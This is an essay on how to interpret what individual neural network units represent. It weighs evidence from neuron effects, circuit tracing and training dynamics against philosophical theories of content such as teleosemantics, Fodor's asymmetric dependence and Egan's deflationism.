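A neuron has only one output vector, so if pictures of cats and pictures of cars both activate it with the same sign, later layers receive the same vector from it in both cases, differing only in size. That vector might promote something to do with cats, something to do with cars, something useful for both, or two unrelated things at once.

Shone and Dunlap found the last of these in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They looked at what neurons contributed to the output, and tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. This is strong evidence that a neuron activated by a mixed list of inputs usually does not have an equally mixed effect. The John neuron would look like a failure of interpretation if neurons were classified by their inputs, even though its effect is unremarkable.

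The finding still allows a neuron to have two unrelated effects at different times. The tokens that w promotes need not be related to those that −w promotes, so a neuron might promote words about sailing when its activation is positive and words about tax when it is negative, but never both at once. On this view, such a neuron represents two things, one for each sign of its activation.

Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. This matters because many later layers can read what a neuron adds to the residual stream. If the next layer read a vector as "John" and the one after read it as something else, the network would have no single use for it. The finding is in slight tension with the reason for the J-lens, which is that representations change between layers. Both can be true, since the meaning is only roughly stable and only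 across most layers, and the logit lens performs worst in the early ones.

The effect of a single neuron is often small. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, though those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. When several neurons contribute to the same answer, switching one off may have no visible effect, so the lack of an effect does not show that the neuron is unused.

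### When neither side is enough

Sometimes describing what a unit represents requires both its inputs and its effect. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) describe a unit that activates mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, and promotes the concept of war. Neither "business competition" nor "war" covers both the inputs and the effect, but together they suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

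Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared descriptions written from activating inputs with descriptions written from the words a unit promotes. They gave each description two tests.

1. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the unit according to the description and five that should not. The description passed if the sentences meant to activate the unit did so more strongly on average.
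2. For the output test, the researchers artificially raised the unit's activation while the model generated text. They did the same for two other units. A judge model then had to pick out which of the three sets of text matched the description.

Descriptions based on inputs did better on the input test, and those based on the logit lens did better on the output test. For neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, input-based descriptions passed the input test 86% of the time, compared with 71% for lens-based ones. For autoencoder latents in Gemma 2's residual stream, input-based descriptions passed the output test 49% of the time, compared with 57% for lens-based ones. Guessing would give about 50% on the input test and 33% on the output test. Descriptions that combined both kinds of evidence generally did best.

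These results support part of the fourth view. A description of what activates a unit can leave out much of what the unit does, so a researcher who wants to know the effect should look at it directly. However, the lens-based descriptions were only moderately good at identifying the effect. They also predicted activations well above chance, so what activates a unit is often related to what it does.

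One weakness of the output test as evidence of use is that it forces a unit to high activations in contexts where the model might never have activated it. The test can therefore show what effects the unit is able to produce without showing how the network normally uses it.

### Following a signal through the network

A more direct approach is to take real inputs that activate a unit and trace where its activation came from and where it went. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, did the first half of this for image classifiers. They took the 100 images that most activated a neuron and calculated how much each neuron i in the layer below contributed to each activation:

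Rᵢ = Aᵢ × ∂A/∂Aᵢ

Here Aᵢ is the lower neuron's activation, and the second factor is how much the upper neuron's activation A changes for a small change in Aᵢ. For the made-up unit max(0, cat + 0.9 car − 0.5), a clear cat gives contributions of 1 from the cat score and 0 from the car score, while a car front gives 0 and 0.9. A clustering algorithm can easily separate these pairs, even though the unit's activations, 0.5 and 0.4, are nearly the same.

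Dreyer and colleagues call the resulting groups "virtual neurons". They split one neuron into a virtual neuron for lipstick and another for boars, and split a second neuron into one for hairy dogs and one for mazes. Clustering by contributions also avoided some misleading splits. For example, one neuron responded to vegetation on the horizon. Clustering by the activations of the whole layer placed some of its pictures far apart because they also contained airplanes or boats. Those objects contributed little to the neuron's activation, so they had little effect on PURE's clusters.

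But the virtual neurons differ only in what drives them. They share one output, so the next layer receives a single number whether lipstick or boars activated the neuron. PURE would probably split the John neuron too, if different earlier neurons drive it for passwords and for Gospels, even though its effect is the same in both cases. Whether a neuron has one role or several can therefore depend on whether one traces its inputs or its effects.

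For a neuron in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, Tigges and colleagues identify the earlier neurons that drive it on particular inputs and the later ones that use its output. They call this a subcircuit, and cluster similar subcircuits into "modes". An input's mode depends on how the network processes it, so two inputs with nothing evident in common can share a mode, and two that look alike can fall into different ones. Tigges and colleagues treat the neuron's computational role as primary and the similarity of the texts as secondary.

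They report that most neurons have either one mode or one mode with overwhelmingly more causal influence than the rest. The remaining neurons have only a few influential modes. They give the example of a neuron for Colorado with a rare extra mode, in which it sometimes has a role involving tornadoes. "Colorado" and "tornado" both end in "-ado", and Colorado has tornadoes, so someone looking only at the inputs could connect them by spelling or by weather. Tracing what later neurons do in each case could help show whether the network uses either connection.

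### How later layers can tell the meanings apart

If a neuron's activation can mean Colorado or a tornado, later layers need more information to distinguish the two. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) proposes that a few other neurons, active at the same time, identify each meaning.

Suppose the Colorado neuron has an activation of 2 for both meanings, and another neuron has an activation of 2 for storms and 0 otherwise. A later neuron that computes

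max(0, Colorado − storm − 0.5)

gives 1.5 when the text is about Colorado and 0 when it is about a tornado. Another that computes

max(0, Colorado + storm − 3)

gives 0 for Colorado and 1 for the tornado. The Colorado neuron sends the same signal both times, but the combination determines what happens next. This simple scheme would go wrong for a storm in Colorado, where the combination is the same as for a tornado, so a real network would need a further neuron to separate them.

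Tigges and colleagues traced two circuits that the model uses to resolve such differences in meaning. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* presents its proposal as a hypothesis, but Gurnee and colleagues' work on compound-word neurons shows that small groups of neurons can identify phrases in this way.

A unit that activates for cats and cars might have disjunctive content, as "sibling" does, or be ambiguous, as "bank" is. On the fourth view, the difference depends on how later layers use the unit, which a list of inputs doesn't show. If later layers respond in the same way to both kinds of activation, "cat or car" describes how the network uses the unit. If they regularly combine it with other neurons to separate cats from cars, the unit is ambiguous, and neither "cat" nor "cat or car" alone describes its use. In the driveway alarm considered earlier, the disjunction would be correct,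 because the network's output depends only on whether a cat or a car is present.

### Small circuits as evidence of use

On this view, a unit represents something only if the network uses it. Arora and colleagues used a simple grammatical task to test whether neurons in Llama 3.1 8B meet this condition. The model had to continue phrases such as "The athlete that the managers like" with a verb that agreed with the subject. Here the correct verb is "does" rather than "do", even though the plural noun "managers" is closer to the verb.

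They measured success by subtracting the score of the wrong verb from the score of the right one. Call this difference m. They then estimated how much each neuron contributed to m, kept the neurons with the largest contributions as a circuit, and set all the others to their average activations. The circuit's faithfulness is

(m with only the circuit − m with no neurons) / (m with the full model − m with no neurons)

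where "no neurons" means that every neuron has its average activation. If the full model gives 4, no neurons give 0 and the circuit alone gives 3.8, faithfulness is 0.95. They also did the reverse, averaging the neurons in the circuit and leaving the rest alone. If little of the original difference survives this, the circuit has left out little that matters.

About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons gave nearly perfect results on both measures. The circuits were about as small as those built from autoencoder latents, and about a hundred times smaller than those built from the individual numbers in the layers' outputs. Each layer's output is the sum of its neurons' output vectors, each multiplied by that neuron's activation. Arora and colleagues suggest that individual neurons work better because each passes through its own nonlinear function, whereas nothing makes the individual numbers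 in the sum special.

In a second task, the model was given a city and had to find the capital of its state. Small sets of neurons handled particular steps, such as getting from the city to the state, and the researchers could change the answer by changing those neurons. A set of neurons that activates for several cities in one state supplies the state, which the model then needs to find the capital. This role is less clear from the inputs alone, which may look like a loose collection of places.

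*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) mentions similar results for arithmetic, where small sets of neurons detect, for example, that a number in a sum falls within a certain range. Together, these experiments are good evidence that networks use individual neurons. But each circuit comes from one task, and the tests measure what the circuit's neurons do together. A neuron that helps with verbs in one sentence could help with something different in another, so a sparse circuit does not show that each of its neurons represents a single thing.

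### When the effect is mixed too

An output vector can have several parts. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, searched for such parts using only the model's weights. They began by observing that neurons known to promote a single concept tend to have very large scores for a few tokens and small scores for the rest. Their method searches for directions that have this pattern but remain close to the neuron's own weight vector. After finding one, it hides the tokens with very large scores and searches again.

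They applied the method to neurons' input weights, which read from the residual stream, and to their output vectors, which write to it. Removing one part from a neuron's input weights could selectively weaken its response to particular inputs, and removing one from its output vector could stop it promoting a particular concept. A neuron's effects can therefore be as disjunctive as the inputs that activate it.

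This seems to conflict with the finding that neurons rarely add two unrelated concepts at once. But the parts may be related, as "John" and "Johnny" are, so Shone and Dunlap could count them as one concept. The number of parts found also depends on the number of searches, and Avrahamy and colleagues ran 50 on each weight vector. When they tested descriptions of the parts found in input weights, 46% to 71% correctly identified something that activated the neuron, compared with 17% to 25% by chance. Many of the parts are real by this test, but counting them would exaggerate how many things a neuron does.

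The opposite mistake is to describe a unit as more unified than it is. *Circuit Insights* (2025) notes that the tokens a unit promotes or suppresses often include unrelated terms, so its instructions allow the language model that writes the descriptions to ignore tokens that are not coherent. This is sensible if those tokens are noise, but if they are a second effect of the unit, a description that ignores them will leave out part of what the unit does. The same difficulty arose with lists of inputs, where a researcher had to decide whether the car pictures were noise.

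Another problem is that later neurons may use the same unit differently. In the pentagon example, neuron A responded equally to cats and cars, and a later neuron detected cats by computing 0.81A − 0.59B. Another later neuron could detect cars by computing 0.81A + 0.59B. If A represents whatever later layers use it for, it represents *cat* for one neuron and *car* for the other. Anyone who holds the fourth view then has to say whether A has two contents or one disjunctive content.

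The weights alone don't show which parts of the network use a unit, because even a strong connection may do nothing useful. Turner and colleagues point out that many connections between learned features in the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused across millions of tokens. This is a good reason to trace real activations, as Tigges and colleagues do, though a trace can miss a rare use that doesn't occur in the sampled texts.

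### Whether a shared word is a shared meaning

The John neuron has an unusually clear effect, but "John" is a word, and unrelated things can share a word. John the Ripper and John the Evangelist have little in common besides the name. By the same standard, a neuron that promoted "bank" after sentences about rivers and after sentences about loans would have a single effect, although most people would say it dealt with two meanings.

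Whether this is a problem depends on what the later layers do with the vector. If they only use it to produce the word, then *the next word is "John"* is an accurate description, and we don't need to look for a deeper connection between the inputs. This is plausible because the neuron is near the end of the model's 32 layers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* also found that a model's last few layers deal less with abstract concepts and more with the words it is about to produce.

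If later layers also use the vector to work out facts about the person or the tool, the description of the neuron should mention more than the word. One could test this by adding or subtracting the vector in a different context. Suppose the model is about to name the author of the second Gospel, and the researcher subtracts the neuron's output vector. If the model writes "John" but goes on to describe Mark, the vector probably affected only the word. If the model's account of the person changes too, either the vector carried more than the word or the model adjusted the rest of its answer to fit the name. To rule out the second explanation, the researcher would have to measure the effect before the model writes the name.

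For a neuron in an earlier layer, a shared word is weaker evidence of a shared meaning. Many later layers process the neuron's output, and they could use it differently for different inputs. The J-lens would average over those differences, so a list headed by "bank" might combine two separate uses.

### A summary of the input or an instruction to later layers

The John neuron's activation can be read as a summary of the input, meaning that the text is at a point where "John" belongs, or as an instruction to the model to raise the score of "John". When the model works as it should, the two readings are nearly equivalent.

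A summary and an instruction can go wrong in different ways. A summary is wrong if it misdescribes the text, while an instruction is bad if following it makes the output worse, and it can also fail because no later part of the network follows it. If the neuron activates correctly but later neurons cancel its output, the summary is still true, although the instruction had no effect. If the neuron activates by mistake when the model is about to write "John" for some other good reason, the summary may be false, but the instruction does no harm.

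Shone and Dunlap prefer a description with elements of both. They interpret a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector", meaning that the context determines whether and how strongly the neuron pushes the model in a fixed direction. Their practical tests support both parts of this description. Steering models with neurons chosen by what activates them and what they contribute worked about as well as methods trained for steering. For detecting harmful text, these neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. This may be because neurons are better understood as instructions than as summaries, but the evidence is only suggestive, since the two tests compared neurons with different methods.

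Reading a unit as an instruction also offers a solution to Fodor's problem. We could not tell from a list of activating inputs whether a fox in dim light was an error or part of the unit's content. If later layers use the unit to make the classifier answer "cat", then the unit's response to the fox pushes the classifier toward a wrong answer, so we can call that response a mistake without adding "fox in dim light" to the description. The same reasoning applies to the igloo that made the classifier label a corridor as a clean room.

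However, this works only if we can separate what a unit is used for from the many other effects of adding its vector to the residual stream. In a Llama model, each later layer first divides the stream by its overall size, so a neuron that makes the stream larger slightly weakens every other signal in it. The John neuron may do this too, but nobody would say that it therefore represents the weakening of other signals. Raising "John" seems to be its function and the weakening a side effect, yet the same activation causes both. Tracing the effects more carefully would reveal more of them without showing which ones are the neuron's function. Philosophers who define content by how a system uses its internal states face the same difficulty, and many of them try to distinguish functions from side effects by asking why the system came to have those states.

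## Fifth view: the unit represents what it was selected to detect

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Only the pumping explains why animals have hearts, so biologists call it the heart's function and treat the noise as a side effect. Many philosophers think that this kind of distinction determines what an internal state represents. On their view, the cat-or-car unit represents whatever training selected it to detect, and its activation by anything else is an error.

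Theories that explain content through functions are called teleosemantics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), most philosophers who hold such theories define a part's function as what earlier parts of its type did that led selection to favor them. A part can therefore have a function that it cannot perform. For example, a damaged pineal gland still has the function of secreting melatonin, even if it secretes none. Likewise, if a unit's function is to detect cats, its activation for a car is an error.

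Neural networks do not reproduce, so anyone who applies these theories to them has to treat training as a form of selection. Philosophers had already broadened the notion of selection for other reasons. Some allow functions that come from learning, and Garson argues that selection can occur without reproduction, as long as some things persist and others do not. Training arguably qualifies, since it strengthens weights that lower the loss and weakens weights that raise it. But it resembles evolution only loosely, because in evolution variants arise and the successful ones persist, whereas gradient descent calculates which small change to each weight should lower the loss, without testing alternatives.

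Cappelen and Dever's *Making AI Intelligible* (2021) gives a reason to think a network's history matters all the same. They imagine a system called SmartCredit, which gives a mortgage applicant named Lucie a score of 550. Its programmers trained it on old cases until its scores came close to those of human credit assessors. With other training data, the same initial program could have ended up estimating people's political affiliation, so its architecture alone cannot make 550 a judgment about credit. Cappelen and Dever look to the system's causal history to explain what the score means. Lucie also asks about a neuron in the middle of the network whose output is 13,483. The bank replies that this number means nothing by itself. A selection theory could give a better answer if someone can work out why training gave the neuron its weights.

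### What the frog represents

The standard test case is a frog that snaps at small, dark, moving things. In its pond these are usually flies, which are food. Suppose an experimenter rolls a lead pellet past the frog and the frog snaps at it. Whether the frog's visual state was wrong depends on what that state represents, and the main theories disagree about what it represents.

Fred Dretske's theory starts from indication. In the strict version, a state indicates a fly only if, given the state and certain background conditions, the probability that a fly is present is 1. Indication alone cannot account for error, because a state that occurs without a fly does not indicate a fly. Dretske therefore proposed that a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating. This allows for error because things sometimes fail to perform their functions.

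But the frog's state indicates flies by indicating small, dark, moving things, so selection for one was also selection for the other. Dretske found the same difficulty in ocean bacteria that contain tiny magnets, which guide them down to mud with little oxygen. If someone lures the bacteria up to their deaths with a bar magnet, their internal magnets fail to indicate low oxygen but correctly indicate the local direction of magnetic north. Dretske answered in 1986 that only a creature able to learn any number of new ways to detect the same thing has states with determinate content, because no fixed list of signs could then be what the state represents. A frog with one inborn way of spotting prey does not meet this condition.

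Ruth Millikan determines what a state represents by looking at the system that uses it. The frog's visual system produces a signal, and its prey-catching system responds to it. The signal represents the condition whose presence explains why that response helped frogs survive in the past. Snapping helped when there was food, so the signal represents frog food, and it is in error when the pellet triggers it.

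Karen Neander looks at the system that produces the state. Selection favored frogs that responded to small, dark, moving things, so the state represents something small, dark and moving. Selection cannot have favored sensitivity to nutritional value, because the frog's eyes and brain have none. *Karen Neander's A Mark of the Mental* notes that Neander reaches this conclusion through a detailed study of how toads process the sight of prey. Mistakes are still possible, but they are rarer. For example, a frog with a damaged thalamus will try to catch an experimenter's hand or its own limbs.

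| Theory | What the frog's state represents | Snapping at a pellet |
|---|---|---|
| Dretske, without the learning requirement | undetermined between a fly and a small, dark, moving thing | undetermined |
| Millikan | frog food | error |
| Neander | something small, dark and moving | correct |

Paul Pietroski's example of the kimu, an invented species, shows where Millikan and Neander disagree. A mutation gives some kimu a brain state that responds to red and that they enjoy. They climb a hill each morning to see red things, which happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's theory, the state represents the absence of snorf. Yet if someone planted a red flag in a crowd of snorf, the kimu would eagerly walk into the crowd. Pietroski concludes that the state represents red, as Neander's theory implies.

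An image classifier can have a unit that responds to grass and that training kept because the cows in the training photographs were standing on grass. The unit's content is *cow* on Millikan's theory and *grass* on Neander's. The unit stays off when the classifier is shown a cow on a beach, as both theories predict. The theories differ only over whether the unit has failed to detect something it should have, and testing it on more pictures will not settle that.

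Some indeterminacy remains whichever side one takes. The frog's state helped frogs survive because it responded to things with a certain look, which led frogs to catch prey, which gave them nutrients. Each of these steps contributed to selection. Agar combines them and says the state represents small, dark, moving frog food. Martínez prefers the natural kind that explains why the look and the nutrition go together, which is roughly *fly*. Daniel Dennett is willing to leave the content undetermined.

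### The cat-or-car unit

Dretske's strict notion of indication works poorly for real units. One unit described earlier activated for 90 pictures of cats, 70 of cars and 10 of other things. If these were its training pictures, the probability of a cat given activation was 90/170, or 0.53, and the probability of a cat or a car was 0.94. Strict indication requires a probability of 1, which is reached only by a description that also covers the other ten pictures. Under that description, none of the activations in training was an error.

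In *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, Buckner (2022) describes a dilemma about indication. If indication requires perfect correlation, mistakes during learning are impossible, although learners make them all the time. If a weaker correlation is enough, the unit indicates cats, "cats or cars", animals, and furry things, each to some degree, and something else has to determine which of these it represents. Buckner points out that Dretske recognized the danger of excusing any error a system makes by changing what it is supposed to indicate.

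On Millikan's theory, the later layers are the consumer. Suppose they use the unit to raise the score for "cat". In training, this lowered the loss when the picture's label was "cat", so the content might be *cat* or, as the closest counterpart to frog food, *picture that labelers call a cat*. Activating for a stuffed toy that people label "toy" would then be an error. Mislabeled photographs raise a problem that critics also raised about the frog. An infected fly is small, dark and edible but does the frog no good, so the content seems to become *food that is not infected*. Similarly, activating for a cat mislabeled "dog" did not lower the loss, so the content seems to become *correctly labeled cat*. Millikan replies that a state can have such specific content only if its producer is sensitive to signs of the difference. Nothing in the pixels shows that a label is wrong, so this reply would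 work for the network too.

On Neander's theory, the unit would represent something more modest, such as the look of a cat's face, so its response to the stuffed toy would be correct. The theory also offers a way to rule out pixel patterns as what the unit represents. A visual system was selected to respond to reflected light as a means of responding to objects. If training likewise favored responding to certain pixel values as a means of responding to cat faces, the unit represents the faces.

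On both theories, whether the unit represents cars depends on its training history. If responding to cars lowered the loss, the unit has either the single content *cat or car* or two contents, *cat* and *car*, depending on whether later layers treated cats and cars alike. If responding to cars never lowered it, every activation for a car is an error.

Such a unit would have been wrong about cars throughout its training. Mendelovici (2012) argues in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation* that theories like Dretske's, Fodor's and Millikan's have difficulty allowing for states that are reliably wrong. In Mendelovici's example, objects might turn out to have no colors, which would make every experience of color mistaken. The cat-or-car unit is an easier case for these theories than a unit that is always wrong, because it is often right about cats, and those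 successes can explain why training kept it.

Nicholas Shea's theory may be the easiest to apply to networks, because it does not need a sharp division between producer and consumer, and nearly every layer of a deep network is both. Shea requires a system to have a task function, which is an outcome that the system produces robustly, meaning in response to a range of inputs and in a range of conditions, and that a process such as natural selection or learning has stabilized. The system must produce this outcome through internal components that stand in useful relations to the environment, such as correlation. If training rewarded a network for answering "cat", and the network now gives that answer for cats of many breeds in many kinds of light, the answer seems to be a task function. A unit in the network would then represent cats if its correlation with cats is what helps the network answer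 correctly.

Critics object that Shea's conditions are too easy to meet. A plant passes the robustness test if it closes its flowers in response to changes in light as well as temperature, but not if it responds to temperature alone. In *Naturalising Representational Content*, Shea argues for pluralism about what gives states their content, so the theory need not treat all units alike. Landau and Keren draw on Shea to suggest that it may make little sense to ask what a model's states represent without reference to a particular task.

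### Fodor's test without history

Fodor's own solution does not rely on history. A fox in poor light makes someone think *dog* only because dogs also cause that thought. If dogs stopped causing it, such foxes would stop causing it too, but dogs would still cause it if foxes did not. Fodor called this relation asymmetric dependence and proposed that a thought is an error when its cause depends on another cause in this way.

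We can apply Fodor's test exactly to the made-up unit, max(0, cat + 0.9 car − 0.5). The fox in dim light has a cat score of 0.6, and removing the cat term turns off the unit's response to it. Changing the constant from −0.5 to −0.65 also turns off the response to the fox, but a clear cat still gives 0.35. The response to the fox therefore depends on the response to cats, but not the reverse, so the response to the fox is an error. The response to a car front is still 0.4 without the cat term, and the response to cats survives without the car term. Neither depends on the other, so the response to the car front is not an error by this test, whatever happened in training.

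The result depends on which changes one chooses. If one instead altered the earlier layers so that clear cats scored 0.4 while dim foxes still scored 0.6, foxes would activate the unit but cats would not. Fodor needs a reason to ignore that change. Removing the cat term also breaks the link to everything that looks like a cat, so the same test could be taken to show that the content is *looks like a cat*. In that case, activating for the fox might not be an error.

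### Responses that begin by chance

A network starts training with random weights, so a unit may respond slightly to cars before it has learned anything. *Incidental polysemanticity* (Lecomte and colleagues, 2023) showed how this chance response can last through training, even when the network has enough neurons to use a separate one for each property.

Their toy network resembles the one that Elhage and colleagues used to study superposition, but it has at least as many hidden neurons, m, as properties, n. Each training input contains a single property, which the network must reproduce. Let Wᵢ be the list of weights that connects property i to the hidden neurons. The network minimizes

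Σᵢ [(1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ ReLU(Wᵢ · Wⱼ)² + λ Σₖ |Wᵢₖ|]

The first term pushes each list toward length 1, so that the network reproduces the property at full strength. The second penalizes interference between properties. The last penalizes activity, and it creates a contest between neurons. Leaving interference aside, and up to a constant, the size of a nonzero weight changes at the rate

(1 − |Wᵢ|²) × (|Wᵢₖ| − θ), where θ = λ / (1 − |Wᵢ|²)

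Weights larger than θ grow, and smaller ones shrink. With |Wᵢ|² = 0.9 and λ = 0.02, θ is 0.2, so a weight of 0.3 grows while a weight of 0.1 shrinks. As |Wᵢ| approaches 1, θ rises, and larger and larger weights shrink to zero until only one is left. That weight usually belongs to the neuron that happened to respond most to the property at the start.

Any two of the n properties have the same initial favorite among the m neurons with probability 1/m. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and when a pair shares a favorite, the two weights have opposite signs half the time. If the signs match, the properties interfere, and the neuron stops representing at least one of them. If the signs are opposite, the final ReLU prevents interference, and both can stay. The expected number of shared neurons is therefore about n²/(4m). For 256 properties, this gives 64 shared neurons in a network with 256 neurons and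 4 in a network with 4,096. Experiments across this range closely matched the formula.

The result depends on the setup. A commenter on the report objected that no two properties ever occurred together in the training data, and predicted that sharing would fall, perhaps to zero, if they often did. The researchers found this plausible but thought most unrelated properties rarely occur together in practice. They acknowledged that networks seldom have this penalty on activity. In Lecomte and colleagues' *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, a later version, noise in the neurons had the same effect as the penalty.

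On a selection theory, a neuron that comes to respond to dogs and airplanes in this way has two contents, and neither response is an error. Training strengthened both responses because the network had to reproduce both properties. Chance determined only that they ended up on the same neuron. Mutations also arise by chance, and natural selection can still give their effects a function.

The toy neurons also differ from the cat-or-car unit in that each responds positively to one property and negatively to the other, so a researcher who interpreted the two poles separately would find one property at each. Lecomte and colleagues suggest that two properties could also share a neuron harmlessly if they never occur in the same context and can be told apart by context. This would be closer to the cat-or-car case, but the main experiments do not test it.

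Adding neurons reduces sharing only slowly. With 256 properties, it takes more than 16,384 neurons to bring the expected number of shared neurons below one. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) gives a stronger guarantee for sparse autoencoders. If the number of latents is far greater than the cube of the number of properties, each property will almost certainly have a latent that, by chance, starts out strongly aligned with it and only weakly aligned with the rest. For 256 properties, the cube is nearly 17 million.

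In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) describe a better candidate for an error. They trained small networks on data from 25 clusters. The correct answer depended on a different input number in each cluster, so a network had to recognize the cluster and then read the right number. Many neurons came to specialize in one cluster, with weights aimed almost entirely at its identity and its relevant number, but they still often activated for other clusters. In networks with the GELU activation function, 78% of the active neurons were specialized, but only 46% of those specialized neurons got more than half of their total squared activation from their own cluster. In networks with the gated ReGLU function, 96% of the specialized neurons did.

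A specialized neuron reads a number that doesn't affect the correct answer in other clusters. If training shaped the neuron for its own cluster, its activations elsewhere look like errors, though they might be harmless because other neurons could cancel them.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a proof that, without any training, a suitable random layer makes every combination "A and B" of its inputs readable from its neurons, with an error that shrinks as the layer gets wider. One could therefore read "cat and car" from neurons that training never selected to detect it.

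On a selection theory, a response can also change from an error to a correct response. If Cammarata is right about how neurons grow, this happened with the response to "do it yourself", which began as a side effect and only later became useful. Nobody could tell from a single activation whether it was an error.

### A network without a history

Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and accidentally producing an exact physical duplicate of a person. This "Swampman" talks and acts like the original, but no part of him is a product of selection. According to standard teleosemantics, his states have no functions and therefore no content, which many people find hard to believe.

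The equivalent for networks is a random number generator that happens to produce the exact weights of a trained classifier. Every experiment would give the same results on both networks, but on this view only the trained network's units would represent anything. The units of an ordinary copy of a trained network would also represent something, because the copy's weights come from the original's training.

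Millikan and Neander reply that the intuition about Swampman is false. In 1700 it was natural to think that there could be water without H₂O, and that was false too. Papineau replies that teleosemantics concerns what content is in the actual world, so an imaginary case cannot refute it. Shea concedes more. As Landau and Keren describe his view, Swampman has no settled content at first but acquires it as he interacts with his surroundings, learns from feedback and develops stable patterns of success. Shea also accepts functions that come from design, which makes the theory easier to extend to artificial systems. But the accidental classifier might never learn from feedback, because many networks run with fixed weights. It would then have to get its content in some other way, perhaps because people kept using it for a task it did well.

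The objection also has a more practical version. Researchers often have a network's final weights but no record of its training, so on this view they could predict everything a unit does without knowing what it represents. Nanay's theory avoids this problem by leaving history out. On this theory, a trait's function is to do whatever would contribute to the organism's fitness. If the theory were applied to a network, whether a unit represents cars would depend on whether responding to them would improve the network's answers now.

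### Content as the target of correction

Besides a system's history, Buckner considers how it would correct itself. On this forward-looking theory, a state represents whatever it reliably tends to track better as the system learns from failed predictions. For example, someone may mistake a wax apple for a real one. If discovering the wax leads them to apply their concept of an apple more carefully, the concept already represented apples when they made the mistake.

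On this view, one could test the cat-or-car unit by continuing the training and watching which responses fade. If the response to dimly lit foxes shrinks while the responses to cats and cars grow sharper, the unit was selected to detect both cats and cars, and its responses to foxes were errors. If the response to cars shrinks too, the unit was selected to detect only cats.

Buckner developed the theory for whole agents that detect their own mistakes, so applying it to a single unit is an extension. A classifier with fixed weights doesn't correct its own mistakes, and someone else has to choose the data for any further training. The unit might come to respond only to cats if it were trained on more labeled photographs, but it might keep both responses if it were trained on pictures for a driveway alarm. Buckner's theory refers to the most likely stable future, but a finished network may not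 have one until its owners decide what to do with it.

### Experiments that would decide a case

The most direct test is to measure whether the response to cars helped. At several points in training, a researcher can set the unit's activation to zero for pictures of cars only and measure the change in the loss. The response was useful if the loss rises, had no effect if it stays the same, and was harmful if it falls. The other units must stay as they were, and if one of them does the same job, a useful response may appear to have no effect.

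The training record gives a second kind of evidence. With plain gradient descent, the weight on the car score ends at

w_end = w_start − η Σₜ gₜcₜ

Here η is the learning rate, cₜ is the car score at step t, and gₜ is how quickly the loss rises as the unit's activation rises, or zero when the unit is off. The sum adds up every change training made to this weight. Training could have produced the weight of 0.9 in very different ways.

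| Starting weight | Total change in training | Final weight | Likely history |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +0.8 | 0.9 | training built the response because it lowered the loss |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | the response was there from the start |
| 1.5 | −0.6 | 0.9 | training was removing the response and had not finished |

All three histories produce the same equation and the same list of activating inputs, but under selection theories the unit's content can depend on which history it had. The middle row also needs the first test, because a weight can stay unchanged if it started at the best value. The car score may have represented something else early in training, while the layers below were still learning.

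Many training methods also shrink every weight slightly at each step. If a weight loses 0.01% per step, 50,000 steps reduce 0.9 to about 0.006 unless something restores it. A weight that is still 0.9 after that has probably been lowering the loss all along. Similarly, in biology, selection maintains a trait long after it has spread by removing harmful mutations.

Researchers could also retrain the network from the same starting weights without any pictures of cars. If the unit still came to respond to cars, that would show that the response can arise without selection for cars. It might be left over from the starting weights or be a by-product of learning about cats. In the original network, the response could still have arisen in the same way and then proved useful. If the response disappeared, that might be because the earlier layers never learned to compute a car score. Keeping the original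 earlier layers fixed would rule out that explanation.

Lecomte and colleagues propose a procedure for separating shared responses that could serve as another test. It duplicates the neuron, halves the output weights of both copies so that the network behaves as before, adds a little noise to their input weights, and continues training. If one copy came to respond to cats and the other to cars, that would suggest the two responses had separate uses. If both copies kept both responses, the network might be using *cat or car* as a single property, or the noise might have been too small to separate the responses.

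## Sixth view: there is no fact about the content beyond a description that serves a purpose

Even a complete record of training would not settle whether the unit that responds to the grass under cows represents *cow* or *grass*. The sixth view holds that no further fact would settle it either, and that neither description is the unit's real content. Researchers choose the one that suits what they want to explain.

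### Content as a gloss

Egan's *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation* defends a view of this kind about brains. Egan starts with a machine that adds. One mapping picks out the physical states that carry out the addition, such as the states that two key presses produce and the state that follows from them. A second mapping assigns contents to those states, such as the numbers 2, 3 and 5. Egan is a realist about the states, which have their causes and effects whether or not anyone interprets them. But what a state represents in the outside world depends partly on the interpreter's interests.

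Egan divides a scientific account of the mind into a "theory proper" and a gloss. The theory proper covers the mathematical function that a system computes, the processes that compute it, and the outside conditions that reliably accompany each internal state. Egan thinks this is enough to explain why the system succeeds and sometimes fails. Saying that a state *represents* something adds a gloss, an informal description that connects the theory to the ability people wanted to understand, such as seeing.

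Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, illustrates the argument with a hypothetical brain cell that is active whenever someone sees a face. This activity is equally consistent with the cell representing faces, face-like shapes, or two dots above a curved line. On Egan's view, a scientist says the cell represents faces because readers want to know how people recognize faces, not because the evidence favors that description over the other two.

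On this view, a scientist can choose only among the descriptions that fit the system, according to their interests. As Egan points out, nobody could justifiably interpret a system's states as representing stock prices unless those states tracked the market. Once someone has chosen a description, a state can be wrong under it, as when a pellet causes the frog's state that means *fly*.

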